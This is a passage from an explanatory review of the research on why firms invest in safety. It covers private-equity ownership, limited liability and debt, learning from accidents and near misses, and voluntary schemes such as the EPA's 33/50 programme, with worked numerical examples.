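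The evidence from health care is much less favourable. A report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), which calls for private-equity reforms, cites research linking private-equity ownership of nursing homes to 11% higher patient mortality. It also cites a 25% rise in complications and an 11.6% cut in staff at hospitals. The nursing-home figure is a correlation, and could mislead if private-equity firms tend to buy homes with sicker residents. But staff cuts could plausibly make care more dangerous.

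### Why the results differ

One explanation for these mixed results is that private-equity owners reduce the harms that cost them money. The table compares four kinds of harm. One of its sources, a study of restaurant chains by Bernstein and Sheen (2016), compared the chains' own restaurants with franchised ones, which the new owners did not run directly.

| Harm | Who bears the cost | Result under private-equity ownership |
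|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries | Workers, but also the employer through lost work, fines and insurance | 11–15% fewer after buyouts |
| Poor restaurant hygiene | Customers, but also the restaurant if they stay away | Better health inspections after buyouts |
| Greenhouse gases | People all over the world | No clear difference from listed firms |
| Deaths in nursing homes | Residents and their families | 11% higher mortality |

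Preventing injuries in a warehouse protects output, because an injured worker stops work and an investigation may stop everyone else. In a nursing home, an extra nurse adds to the wage bill, and a family may never learn whether another nurse would have saved their relative. The pattern fits the decision rule, since the owner bears more of the loss in the first two rows. However, the four results come from different methods. Only 2.3% of the firms in the emissions data had private-equity owners, so Shive and Forster could have missed a moderate difference.

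Even workplace safety doesn't always protect output. In a coal mine, a manager who stops a machine to repair it loses production now, and the fault might never have hurt anyone. When safety and output conflict like this, the lost production is part of the cost c, and an owner under pressure for profit has a reason to avoid that loss.

The ownership studies by Shive and Forster, Gilje and Wittry, and Cohn and colleagues measured emissions, injuries, deaths and violations, but not safety spending, so a fall in injuries doesn't prove that the owner invested more in safety. Executives interviewed by Cohn and colleagues described closer monitoring and simpler ways of working. One retailer, Garden Ridge Pottery, replaced its peg-board displays with shelves because shelves took less time to stock. The shelves may also have prevented injuries, but the company would probably have bought them anyway.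 The hospital staffing figure is closer to a measure of spending, but it includes staff who have little to do with safety.

Owners who plan to sell soon can also have less reason to invest in safety. Suppose a measure costs $2 million, lasts 20 years and saves the owner an expected $150,000 a year. Ignoring interest, an owner who keeps the plant for 20 years would save $3 million, so the measure is worth buying. An owner who plans to sell after five years would save $750,000 before the sale, so the measure is worth buying only if the next owner will pay at least $1.25 million more for the safer plant.

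An owner who expects to sell a company has a stronger reason to prevent common injuries, such as sprains, than to prevent disasters. Common injuries show up in the company's record within a few years, where a buyer can check them, but a buyer can't easily see that the risk of an explosion has halved. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for private-equity owners to sell.

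But private-equity firms don't necessarily have shorter horizons than stock-market investors. A former private-equity executive told the researchers that his firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall in the first two years, and that listed companies "don't have that luxury". Injuries also fell more after buyouts of companies that many stock analysts had followed, or whose shareholders had traded often. The buyouts may have freed managers from pressure for quick profits. But analysts mostly follow large companies, so the larger fall in injuries may also reflect some other difference between the companies.

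### Limited liability

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but they don't have to pay the rest of its debts. As a result, even wealthy shareholders can behave like the person in Shavell's illustration who can't pay in full.

A firm with $100 million in assets can lose at most $100 million, even if it causes a $500 million accident. The $2 million measure in the earlier example, which lowers the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, is therefore worth only $1 million to this firm. The firm would turn it down even if it knew that every victim would sue and win. In the decision rule, s is 20%. If the accident would cost $5 billion, s is 2%, and the measure is still worth $1 million.

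A large group can limit its losses from an accident by running a dangerous plant through a small subsidiary. A parent company with $10 billion of assets may own a subsidiary with only $100 million, and courts don't usually make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. This weakens one reason to expect large organisations to be safer, which is that they have more to lose. A safety researcher who records the size of the whole group would therefore overstate how much of the loss it expects to bear.

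Borrowing reduces the owners' stake further. Suppose the firm with $100 million of assets owes $80 million to banks. If the accident bankrupts it, the shareholders lose only their $20 million, so the measure is worth $200,000 to them. The banks could lose most of their $80 million, which gives them a reason to require precautions as a condition of the loan. But they have to find out about the danger first, and they too ignore any harm beyond what they lent.

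Private-equity buyouts usually add debt to the acquired company. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a study in which private-equity ownership made bankruptcy ten times as likely. An owner who has already recovered their investment from the company may have little to lose if it has an accident.

Even firms that can afford to pay for the harm they cause may not have to pay for all of it. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively. The harm from the resulting addiction and overdoses can far exceed what the law makes the companies pay. Giving such a company more assets, or making its parent liable, would not close this gap, because the law does not hold the company liable for all the harm.

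Shavell's argument implies carelessness only to the extent that money motivates the people in charge. Even if shareholders lose little in an accident, managers may lose their jobs and reputations, and some could be killed. If a parent company abandons a bankrupt subsidiary, customers and regulators may still hold the whole group responsible. Avoiding these losses is a benefit of safety that belongs in B, and it could outweigh a low s.

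### Debt, profits and pressure for earnings

A firm that is short of cash may put off a safety measure that would pay for itself. For example, machine guards might cost $100,000 now and save $150,000 in injury costs over three years. A firm that needs all its spare cash to repay a loan this year can't buy them unless it can borrow more. Loan agreements can also require a firm to pay its spare cash to lenders.

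Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates at listed companies rise with debt and when the parent company has less money to pay for operations. They also found that companies with more injuries had lower market values. Cohn and colleagues, who summarise these results, calculate that the fall in injuries after a buyout would correspond to a 1.2% to 1.6% increase in the company's value. If safety adds value, cutting it when money is tight probably loses shareholders more than it saves. However, a low injury rate may just be a sign of a well-run company, which would be worth more anyway.

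The buyout data provide some further support, because injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt. However, the relationship was statistically weak, and the researchers knew the later debt of only some companies. Injuries still fell on average, so the new owners' other changes must have more than offset the effect of the extra debt. In Shive and Forster's data on the largest emitters, each additional percentage point of debt relative to assets was associated with about 2% more greenhouse gas emissions.

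A company with plenty of money can still underfund safety. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to Cohn and colleagues, investigators found that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from the draft budget in each of the two previous years. BP was one of the world's largest oil companies and could have paid for the valve, but its management had set targets that limited spending.

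The type of debt may matter as well as the amount. *What Distinguishes EMAS Participants?* (Bracke, Verbeke and Dejonckheere, 2007) studied 436 large listed companies in Europe, 38 of which had joined EMAS, the European Union's voluntary environmental management scheme. It divided each company's funding into percentages of shareholders' money, long-term debt and short-term debt, so a higher percentage of one meant a lower percentage of at least one other.

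Companies that relied less on short-term debt were more likely to join. Replacing ten percentage points of short-term debt with shareholders' money was associated with 78% higher odds of membership. For a company with an average chance of joining, that would raise the probability from about 9% to 14%. Replacing it with long-term debt was associated with 58% higher odds. Long-term lenders may demand evidence that a company controls its environmental risks, since they can't get their money back quickly. Companies with few debts due soon may also find it easier to plan a costly management system.

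This study measures membership, and a company counted as a member if just one of its sites had joined. The financial figures are averages for 1998 to 2004, so for some companies they may include years after they joined. Bracke and colleagues had no comparable data on environmental performance, so they could not check whether members polluted less.

Companies with higher profit margins were, if anything, slightly less likely to join, but this result was not statistically significant when the researchers used a slightly different model. Of five earlier studies that Bracke and colleagues review, one found that profitable firms did more for the environment, one found that they did less, and three found no significant difference. A profitable firm can afford more precautions, but it may also face less competition and have less need to impress customers.

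Managers may also cut safety because investors expect higher earnings. Gilje and Wittry tested this using changes in the price of coal, which no single mine controls. When the price falls, so do profits, and shareholders who know little about mining can't easily tell whether to blame the market or the managers. Managers may then try to protect their jobs by getting more coal from each worker. An owner who runs the mine already knows why profits fell.

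The differences in safety and productivity between listed and private ownership arose entirely in years when coal prices were falling, which fits this account closely. A lack of cash is a weaker explanation, because private mines also suffer when prices fall, and listed companies usually find it easier to raise money.

Shive and Forster's evidence on earnings pressure is more mixed. Listed companies whose share prices reacted strongly to earnings news emitted more greenhouse gas, but this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features of the companies' governance. They also report higher emissions at companies with "golden parachutes", which promise executives a large payment if they lose their jobs in a takeover. If fear of dismissal were the main reason for polluting, these companies should have emitted less.

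## Do organisations invest more after an accident?

An accident gives managers new reasons to spend on safety, because it can make the hazard look worse and brings closer outside scrutiny. But it can also use up the money needed for precautions, and managers who blame it on bad luck have no reason to change anything.

How a firm responds depends largely on whose accident it was. It may react strongly to a death in its own plant but hardly at all to a near miss or a competitor's accident, and any reaction may fade. Most researchers in this field, like those who studied ownership, measured accidents rather than spending.

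### Disasters and business preparedness

Businesses that have been through a disaster are usually better prepared for the next one. Dahlhamer and D'Souza found a link between past disasters and preparedness in both Memphis and Des Moines. In 1997, eight years after a major earthquake in Santa Cruz County, California, the Disaster Research Center surveyed businesses there and received 933 replies. Businesses with more disaster experience, measured by the extent to which they had lost utilities such as power and water, had prepared more. *Assessing preparedness of small businesses for hurricane disasters* also lists earlier disasters among the factors that affected how business owners in Mississippi prepared.

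Organisations don't always invest more after an accident. Sadiq's national survey of employees included data on past flooding, but only an organisation's size and age predicted all three of his measures. PreventionWeb's *New research examines why some firms prepare for disasters and others don't* describes surveys by Jennifer Oetzel and Chang Hoon Oh in 18 disaster-prone countries and in New York City and Miami. Managers were more likely to prepare if their company had been through a disaster, and more likely still if it also learned from other organisations. Oetzel and Oh suggest that some managers learn nothing because they don't expect the next disaster to resemble the last one, while others learn but lack the influence to change company policy.

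In all of these surveys, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of location. A shop on a flood plain is more likely to have flooded before, and its owner has more reason to prepare even if it hasn't. Owners who had been flooded would therefore be better prepared on average, even if none of them had learned from the flood.

Asking managers what they will do differently avoids this problem, but it reveals only their intentions. In late 2017, just after three hurricanes, the insurer FM Global commissioned a telephone poll of 101 finance executives at large companies with operations in Texas, Florida or Puerto Rico. According to *Senior financial executives at major U.S. companies admit incomplete preparations*, 68% said they would change how they managed risk. While 57% promised new or better recovery plans, only 40% said they would invest more in managing risk and preventing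 losses or would reassess their supply chains. The poll could not show whether the companies carried out these plans.

### How accidents can fall without new spending

Researchers who compare an organisation before and after an accident face a statistical problem called regression to the mean. An organisation that has had an unusually bad year will, on average, have a better one next, even if it changes nothing.

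If 100 identical plants average 0.5 accidents a year each, and accidents happen independently and at random, the chance that a plant has k accidents in a year is e^(−0.5) × 0.5ᵏ / k!, which gives the following pattern.

| Accidents this year | Number of plants | Average this year | Average next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two or more | 9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

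The nine worst plants were merely unlucky, so next year they will average 0.5 accidents, like all the others. A researcher who followed only those nine would see accidents fall by 77% and might conclude that the managers had learned from the earlier ones. Comparing the nine with the other plants in the following year would reveal the mistake, because their averages would be the same.

Differences between real plants create the opposite error. A plant with old equipment is more likely to have an accident both this year and next, so past accidents can predict more accidents even if every manager reacts to them sensibly. A good study has to account for both errors.

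### A firm's own accidents

The largest estimate comes from American coal mines. According to a release from BYU, Madsen's university, *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used federal records for 1983 to 2006, covering 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. A fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before.

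Madsen found that a mine's risk dropped below its usual level and then rose back to it. Regression to the mean does not explain this pattern well, because it would return the risk to its usual level after a bad year and leave it there.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Madsen calculates that a mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, the 938 fatal accidents would be followed within two years by only seven or eight more at the same mines, and a fall of 85% would leave about one. The mines that had accidents were probably larger and more dangerous than average, so the true numbers may be higher, but the estimate must still depend on few events. Madsen also could not tell from his data what the mines had done differently. He suspects that a death mainly reminds people to follow existing safety procedures, which might cost the company very little.

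*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more of these events in the previous three years had slightly fewer afterwards. Having ten more events in the past year was associated with about 0.4 fewer per 100,000 departures, or 10% of the average rate.

This could be partly an effect of size. Large airlines have more accidents in total because they fly more, but they have fewer per departure, with 1.2 events per 100,000 departures at the twelve largest airlines and 8.8 at the smallest class. Haunschild and Sullivan adjusted for size, but if the adjustment was imperfect, any remaining effect of size would look like learning.

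The variety of causes seemed to matter more than the number of accidents. Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had causes that were more varied by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a reduction equal to 41% of the average rate. After adjustment for variety, the number of past events was no longer statistically significant. However, airlines with more accidents have usually had more kinds of accident, so the two effects are hard to separate.

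One executive gave the researchers an example of how having different kinds of accidents can help an airline learn. At his airline, a pilot took off without having the ice removed from the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines. In both of these seemingly unrelated accidents, people had been hurrying because the airline put so much emphasis on leaving on time. After the first accident alone, the airline might have just blamed the pilot.

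Rocket launches fail often enough to study in the same way. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes. They reviewed more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to have later launches fail.

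The method may partly explain the launch result. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the usual test, which predicts whether an attempt will fail from the number of past successes and failures. They applied it to random records of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. The test still tended to indicate that past failures made new ones less likely. About half the results were statistically significant at the 5% level, when only 5% should have been by chance.

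To see why, suppose that an organisation fails on its 100th attempt and next on its 220th. Between these failures, its count of past successes grows while its count of past failures stays the same. Every such run ends in a failure, so among attempts with the same number of past failures, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression offsets this false effect by estimating that past failures make failure less likely.

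Bennett and Snyder list the airline and launch studies among those that used similar models, but say this doesn't necessarily refute them. The launch study is more open to their criticism because it used running totals of successes and failures. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over only three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Haunschild and Sullivan also argued against regression to the mean, but only for a narrower result. Airlines that had repeated accidents with a particular cause later had fewer accidents with that cause, but only where it was the sole cause. They reasoned that luck would have produced the same fall in accidents with several causes.

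Bennett and Snyder then tried their own method on more than 111,000 American liver transplants, to see whether a patient's death within a day of surgery changed the risk for the next patient at the same hospital. The risk rose by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of about 1%, and earlier deaths made no clear difference. The hospitals may have had a temporary problem that affected both patients, such as a tired team or a faulty procedure. Transplant patients are very ill, though, and a surgeon may learn little from a death that nobody could have prevented.

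### Near misses

A near miss can reveal the same danger as a disaster, with almost no harm. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. A few months later, insulation struck the shuttle Columbia, and its crew of seven died. According to strategy+business, investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA regarding the Atlantis mission as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

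He and Madsen found that launch organisations in general learned little from near misses. The mines learned only slightly more from minor accidents. A minor accident made a fatal one 7% less likely in the following year, but the effect then disappeared.

Airlines may do better at learning from incidents. Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents separately from accidents and found that airlines with more past incidents had fewer later ones. Each incident had about as much effect on later incidents as an accident had on later accidents. This result was no longer significant when they adjusted for variety across incidents. Airlines have unusually good records to learn from, because American investigators record serious incidents as well as crashes, and in 1984 the aviation regulator set up a computerised system that greatly increased the number reported. A factory where workers keep quiet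 about near misses would not have such records.

### Accidents at other firms

Managers may do nothing after an accident at another firm, even when they know their own plant has the same fault. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made changes to the aircraft's water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995.

In Madsen's data, a fatal accident at any American mine made one at every other mine 2.5% to 3% less likely. The effect was small, but there were about 39 such accidents a year (938 over 24 years), and most mines never had one of their own. The effect grew stronger after three or four years. According to the BYU release, this was because of tighter regulation. If so, many mines were complying with new rules rather than investing voluntarily. An industry can also respond together without a new law, as American chemical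 companies did when they set up Responsible Care after Bhopal.

The evidence from airlines is harder to interpret. Airlines with many types of aircraft became safer as the whole industry gained experience, while those with one or a few types did not. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with mixed fleets have specialist departments to analyse industry data, or that regulators press them harder. But they measured the industry's experience by the miles it had flown, so they could not separate the effect of lessons from other airlines' crashes from that of better aircraft and new rules.

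Publicity about one employer's violations has a better-documented effect on others. From 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, sent press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers it had fined at least $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to study what happened at other workplaces. A company fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000 probably have similar safety records, but only the first would normally get a press release. If workplaces near the first company improve more than those near the second, the publicity is the likely reason. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because it should affect both groups equally.

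A single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have, and injuries also fell. Duke University, where Johnson worked, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), the affected employers were nearby and in the same industry.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, such as demanding higher pay or leaving. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

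Researchers can see violations only where inspectors go, which makes compliance hard to measure. Johnson addresses this problem in an appendix. A press release's benefit would look too small if it encouraged workers at dangerous sites to call in inspectors, who would then find more violations, and too large if it drew inspectors towards safer sites.

These employers were moving closer to what the law already required, so the study doesn't show that publicity leads firms to go beyond the law. OSHA also issued its releases for violations, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Still, the result suggests that firms respond to another firm's trouble when they can see that the same thing might happen to them and when their own workers are likely to hear about it.

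### How long the effect lasts

Mines' extra caution after a death fades within five years, much faster than it would if managers were simply learning from the evidence. Suppose a manager thinks her plant is equally likely to have a 1% or a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, which averages 2.5%. An accident makes the higher figure four times as likely as the lower one, so her estimate should rise to 3.4%. Five years without another accident should then reduce it only to 3.3%, because a plant with a 4% annual risk still has an 82% chance of going that long without one.

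Staff turnover could explain some of the forgetting. Madsen notes that 37% of mine employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40% of the workers employed at the time of an accident would remain after two years, and 10% after five. New workers probably leave sooner than experienced ones, so the real figures should be somewhat higher.

Madsen and Desai found that lessons lasted longer in the launch industry. Organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At that rate, they would still have 56% of the lessons from a failure after five years. Long reports may preserve more than miners' memories do. However, these estimates also depend on running totals of past failures and successes, so the problem Bennett and Snyder identified may affect them too.

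Drug companies provide more direct evidence, because researchers could observe what the companies did as well as what went wrong. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organisations swing between safety and other goals. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), they studied 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies tested drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials, but applied for fewer patents. They later became less cautious. None of the companies managed to focus equally on safety and innovation at the same time, which suggests that they gave up some innovation for safety.

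Regression to the mean is less of a worry here, because bad luck with one drug doesn't directly change how many trials a company runs. But some of the extra testing may not have been voluntary. The researchers counted a drug's rejection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, as a serious error, and a company that still wants approval may have to run more trials.

Investors who want new products and new executives with other priorities pull attention away from safety. In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Polidoro adds that journalists and the public move on, and that early success in preventing a repeat makes managers feel safe. Successful precautions can therefore lose support, because managers take the absence of accidents as a sign that they can ease off.

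### Spending before and after a breach

An organisation that invests in safety only after an accident can lose more than the investment would have cost. Suppose a security system costs a hospital $300,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $4 million data breach from 10% to 5%. If the hospital waits for a breach before buying, it will wait ten years on average and have one breach, whereas buying at the start would cut the expected number of breaches over those ten years to 0.5. Waiting therefore adds $2 million in expected losses, far more than the price of the system.

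Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared proactive and reactive security investments in American health care, using data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, they counted an investment as proactive if the organisation made it before a breach and reactive if it responded to one. Co-author Eric Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that proactive investments were associated with fewer security failures and gave better value for money.

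Part of this difference may arise because the hospitals that invested after a breach had weaker security or more attractive data to begin with. They could go on having more breaches even if they spent their money just as well. The researchers used a Cox model, a regression that estimates how different features change the rate of breaches over time, but it can't adjust for weaknesses that nobody measured. The comparison also doesn't show how often a breach leads a hospital to spend more, because it only concerns how well each kind of spending works.

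Not all of this spending was voluntary either. American law requires a minimum level of spending on hospital data security, as Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) note. They also argue that some hospitals adopt security practices only symbolically, which affects how much protection they get for their money. A hospital that has just told its patients about a breach has an obvious reason to buy something it can announce, even if its staff never learn to use it properly.

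## How far is voluntary action a response to regulators?

Some of the firms that became safer after an accident were probably responding to regulators as well as to the accident. A firm can also act before regulators do. It may hope that inspectors will then leave it alone, which benefits only that firm, or it may hope to prevent a new law, which also benefits competitors that did nothing. Both gains count towards B in the decision rule, but they give different firms a reason to act.

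### Who joined the 33/50 programme

Much of the evidence comes from the 33/50 programme, an American scheme to reduce releases of toxic chemicals. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress made factories report their releases of more than 320 toxic chemicals every year, and the reports went into a public database. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 of these chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, the agency eventually invited 10,167 firms to join. Only 1,294 accepted, but they produced 58.8% of the releases.

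Firms that joined had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and more than 82% set specific targets. They could abandon these plans without penalty, so most of their cuts were voluntary. The exceptions were cuts in two ozone-damaging chemicals, which governments were already phasing out by treaty and which made up less than 15% of the releases.

Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join the EPA's voluntary programme. In an earlier article for the magazine Resources, based on more than 7,000 firms, they reported that profitability made no significant difference. They also found that the EPA's efforts to recruit firms affected participation. The agency consulted extensively with the first 555 companies it invited, and at one point as many as 60% of them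 were members. It had little contact with the roughly 6,000 it invited later, and fewer than 15% of those joined. The first group consisted of the biggest polluters, so the EPA's persuasion may explain some of the apparent effect of pollution.

Innes and Sam compared 165 manufacturers that joined with 160 that did not. The joiners had an average of about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 for the others, and spent more than eleven times as much on research. They also had worse records. In 1989 and 1990, regulators took enforcement action under the Clean Air Act against 42% of the joiners and 10% of the others. The joiners were also potentially liable for an average of 5.4 sites under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, compared with 1.1 for the others.

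These differences overlap, because a big company has more plants to inspect and more old waste sites. Innes and Sam's averages imply that 81% of the firms with a recent enforcement action joined, compared with 40% of the rest. The gap shrank from about 40 percentage points to 12 after they adjusted for size, releases, industry and other features.

Other studies of the same programme used different samples. *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) covers 218 manufacturers from the Standard & Poor's 500 index of large American companies. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) asked whether a programme with no specific reward for joining can reduce emissions, and a supplement to their paper covers 368 firms. The table shows which firms were more likely to join, after adjusting for other features.

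| Feature of the firm | Innes and Sam | Videras and Alberini | Vidovic and Khanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | More likely | More likely | No clear difference |
| Liable for more Superfund sites | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| More recent inspections or enforcement actions | More likely | More likely | No clear difference |
| Higher research spending | More likely (weak evidence) | Less likely | More likely |
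| Sells to consumers | No clear difference | No clear difference | Slightly less likely |
| In states with more environmentalists | More likely | Not tested | Less likely |

Superfund liability is the only feature all three agree on. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found the same among chemical companies, and concluded that firms joined partly to avoid future liabilities and the cost of complying with regulations.

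The disagreement about size may come from how the researchers measured it. Vidovic and Khanna counted a firm's facilities, while the other two studies counted employees. Arora and Cason had both measures and found that only the number of employees mattered.

Research spending is harder to interpret. Its coefficient was 0.004 in Innes and Sam's study, which measured total spending; −18.1 in Videras and Alberini's, which measured spending per employee; and 8.3 in the supplement by Vidovic and Khanna, which measured spending as a share of sales. These different measures make the coefficients incomparable, and total spending also partly reflects firm size. The results therefore don't reliably show that research-intensive firms were keener to join.

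The evidence on environmentalists is no firmer. Innes and Sam measured their strength by membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Before adjustment for other factors, joiners operated in states with slightly fewer members than non-joiners. Membership was positively related to joining only after adjustment, and Vidovic and Khanna found a negative relationship.

### Lighter inspection as a reward

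The EPA said members would receive "no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam argue that regulators rewarded them anyway, by inspecting them less often. To join, a firm had to plan how to reduce its emissions, which could mean auditing its plants and changing how it managed them. Further reductions then cost less, so the firm was likely to pollute less. Regulators wanted this, so they had a reason to encourage firms to join.

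Such a reward is worth most to firms that expect many inspections. In the two years before the programme, inspectors visited the average joiner's plants 6.7 times a year and the average non-joiner's 1.3 times. If each visit cost a firm $20,000 in staff time and legal advice, 37% fewer visits would save the average joiner about $50,000 a year and the average non-joiner less than $10,000. This would explain why firms with poor records joined, even though nobody could force them to keep their promises.

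Members did receive fewer inspections than the rest of their record would predict. Inspectors visited 32% of joining firms' plants in a given year before the programme and 30% afterwards. At other firms, the share rose from 25% to 28%. After adjusting for pollution, past violations and other features of the plants, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of being inspected by 26%, the number of inspections by 37%, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. They also estimate that joining reduced pollution, which their account requires, but other researchers dispute that estimate.

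The inspection figures could partly reflect regression to the mean. Joiners' plants were at first more likely than other plants to be inspected in a given year, but later they were about equally likely, as would happen if some firms had joined after a spell of unusually frequent inspections. Innes and Sam's method accounts for lasting differences between plants, but not for a temporary run of inspections that led a firm to join.

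Enforcement actions are less open to this objection. Joiners' plants began with a slightly lower rate of enforcement actions than the others, at 5.2% a year against 6.1%, and the gap then widened to 7.5% against 10.6%. However, the estimated effect of membership varied widely, with reductions of 31% in 1992, 17% in 1994 and 44% in 1995.

Arora and Cason looked for favourable treatment of 33/50 members and did not find it. In 1993 the EPA fined 23 companies under another law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the eight that were members received the highest fines. But Arora and Cason did not adjust for company size, and larger companies may commit larger violations. They also point out that states carry out most environmental enforcement, so the EPA, a federal agency, would have had difficulty protecting members. Innes and Sam's data include state inspections, which makes their result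 more surprising, but also more informative if it is right.

The first step of the account has the weakest support, because Vidovic and Khanna found that past inspections and enforcement actions did not predict joining. Firms could also have joined because they wrongly believed that regulators would treat them leniently. Managers were not asked what they expected in any of these studies.

### Customers, savings and publicity

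Several other motives could have led the same firms to join. If consumers pay more for products from cleaner companies, firms that sell directly to the public should be keener to join than those that sell to other firms. Arora and Cason found higher participation in industries that advertised more, and Khanna and Damon found that closeness to consumers mattered. Neither Innes and Sam nor Videras and Alberini could confirm this. The difference may be due to timing, since Khanna and Damon studied the programme's first years and Videras and Alberini studied its last. Innes and Sam suggest instead that the earlier studies left out other reasons for joining, such as the fear of a boycott.

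A firm might also want a good reputation with investors, neighbours or officials. Videras and Alberini found that companies that published environmental reports were more likely to join all three of the programmes they studied. But 33/50 brought its members little publicity. Innes and Sam note that even a researcher had trouble getting their names.

Firms may also have joined to save money, because the EPA gave members technical advice. Firms that are poor at developing their own technology would gain most from this advice, which fits Videras and Alberini's finding that firms with low research spending were more likely to join. It also fits Khanna and Damon's finding that firms with older equipment were keener to join. However, it doesn't fit the positive link between research spending and joining in the other studies.

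In Innes and Sam's sample, the firms that joined had reduced their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for those that did not. On average, then, the joiners had more left to cut, which counts against critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of the required cuts.

Videras and Alberini followed the same companies across three programmes to distinguish a wish for lighter regulation from a general wish to look clean. Besides 33/50, they studied Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, and WasteWi$e, which promoted recycling and less packaging. Regulation was strict for the toxic chemicals in 33/50 but weak for the pollution that the other two programmes covered. Firms with bad records should therefore have preferred 33/50 if they wanted gentler treatment from regulators, but been drawn to all three if they only wanted to improve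 their image.

The results mostly fit the second explanation. Each additional Superfund site raised a firm's score for joining 33/50 by 0.014 and its score for joining Green Lights by only 0.002, and lowered its score for joining WasteWi$e by 0.002. (The regression converts these scores into probabilities, so 0.014 does not mean 1.4 percentage points.) However, a firm with many toxic waste sites may also use more toxic chemicals, which would make a programme about toxic chemicals more relevant to it. Videras and Alberini found no effect of toxic releases per employee, but releases per employee don't measure how much a firm could cut in total.

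The fall in inspections is the best evidence for Innes and Sam's account over the alternatives, because neither green consumers nor technical advice would directly reduce inspections. But a firm might have joined for the publicity and received lighter inspection as a side benefit.

### Preventing a new law

Firms that expect a new law have a different reason to act, because they may be able to prevent it. Economists call this pre-emption. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled voluntary pollution cuts as a way to discourage campaigners from lobbying for regulation.

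Suppose a law would cost an industry $10 million and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $5 million. If the firms jointly spend $3 million on voluntary measures, the chance falls to 10% and the expected cost to $1 million. They would spend $3 million to save an expected $4 million, so acting together is worthwhile.

But if the industry consists of ten equal firms, none of them has a reason to act alone. Suppose one firm spends its $0.3 million share and lowers the chance of the law by four percentage points, a tenth of the total reduction. The law would cost this firm $1 million, so it saves an expected $0.04 million. Its nine competitors save $0.36 million between them without spending anything. Even if the other nine had already acted, the tenth firm would rather stay out, because joining them would still save it only $0.04 million.

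A larger firm keeps more of the benefit. A firm with a share m of the industry spends $3 million × m on its part of the work. This lowers the chance of the law by 0.4 × m, and the law would cost the firm $10 million × m, so its expected saving is $4 million × m². If the firm acts alone, this saving exceeds its spending only when m is greater than 75%.

| Firm's share of the industry | Cost of acting alone | Firm's own gain |
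|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.30 million | $0.04 million |
| 50% | $1.50 million | $1.00 million |
| 80% | $2.40 million | $2.56 million |
| 100% | $3.00 million | $4.00 million |

Few industries have a firm with 80% of the market. But a concentrated industry also has fewer firms that need to agree, and they can more easily see which of them are not doing their part.

A trade association can solve the problem in an industry with many firms. In the example, a firm that drops out of the joint effort saves $0.3 million and loses $0.04 million. It will stay in if dropping out brings a further loss worth more than $0.26 million, such as the loss of its membership. The American chemical industry's association used this method when it made Responsible Care compulsory for members.

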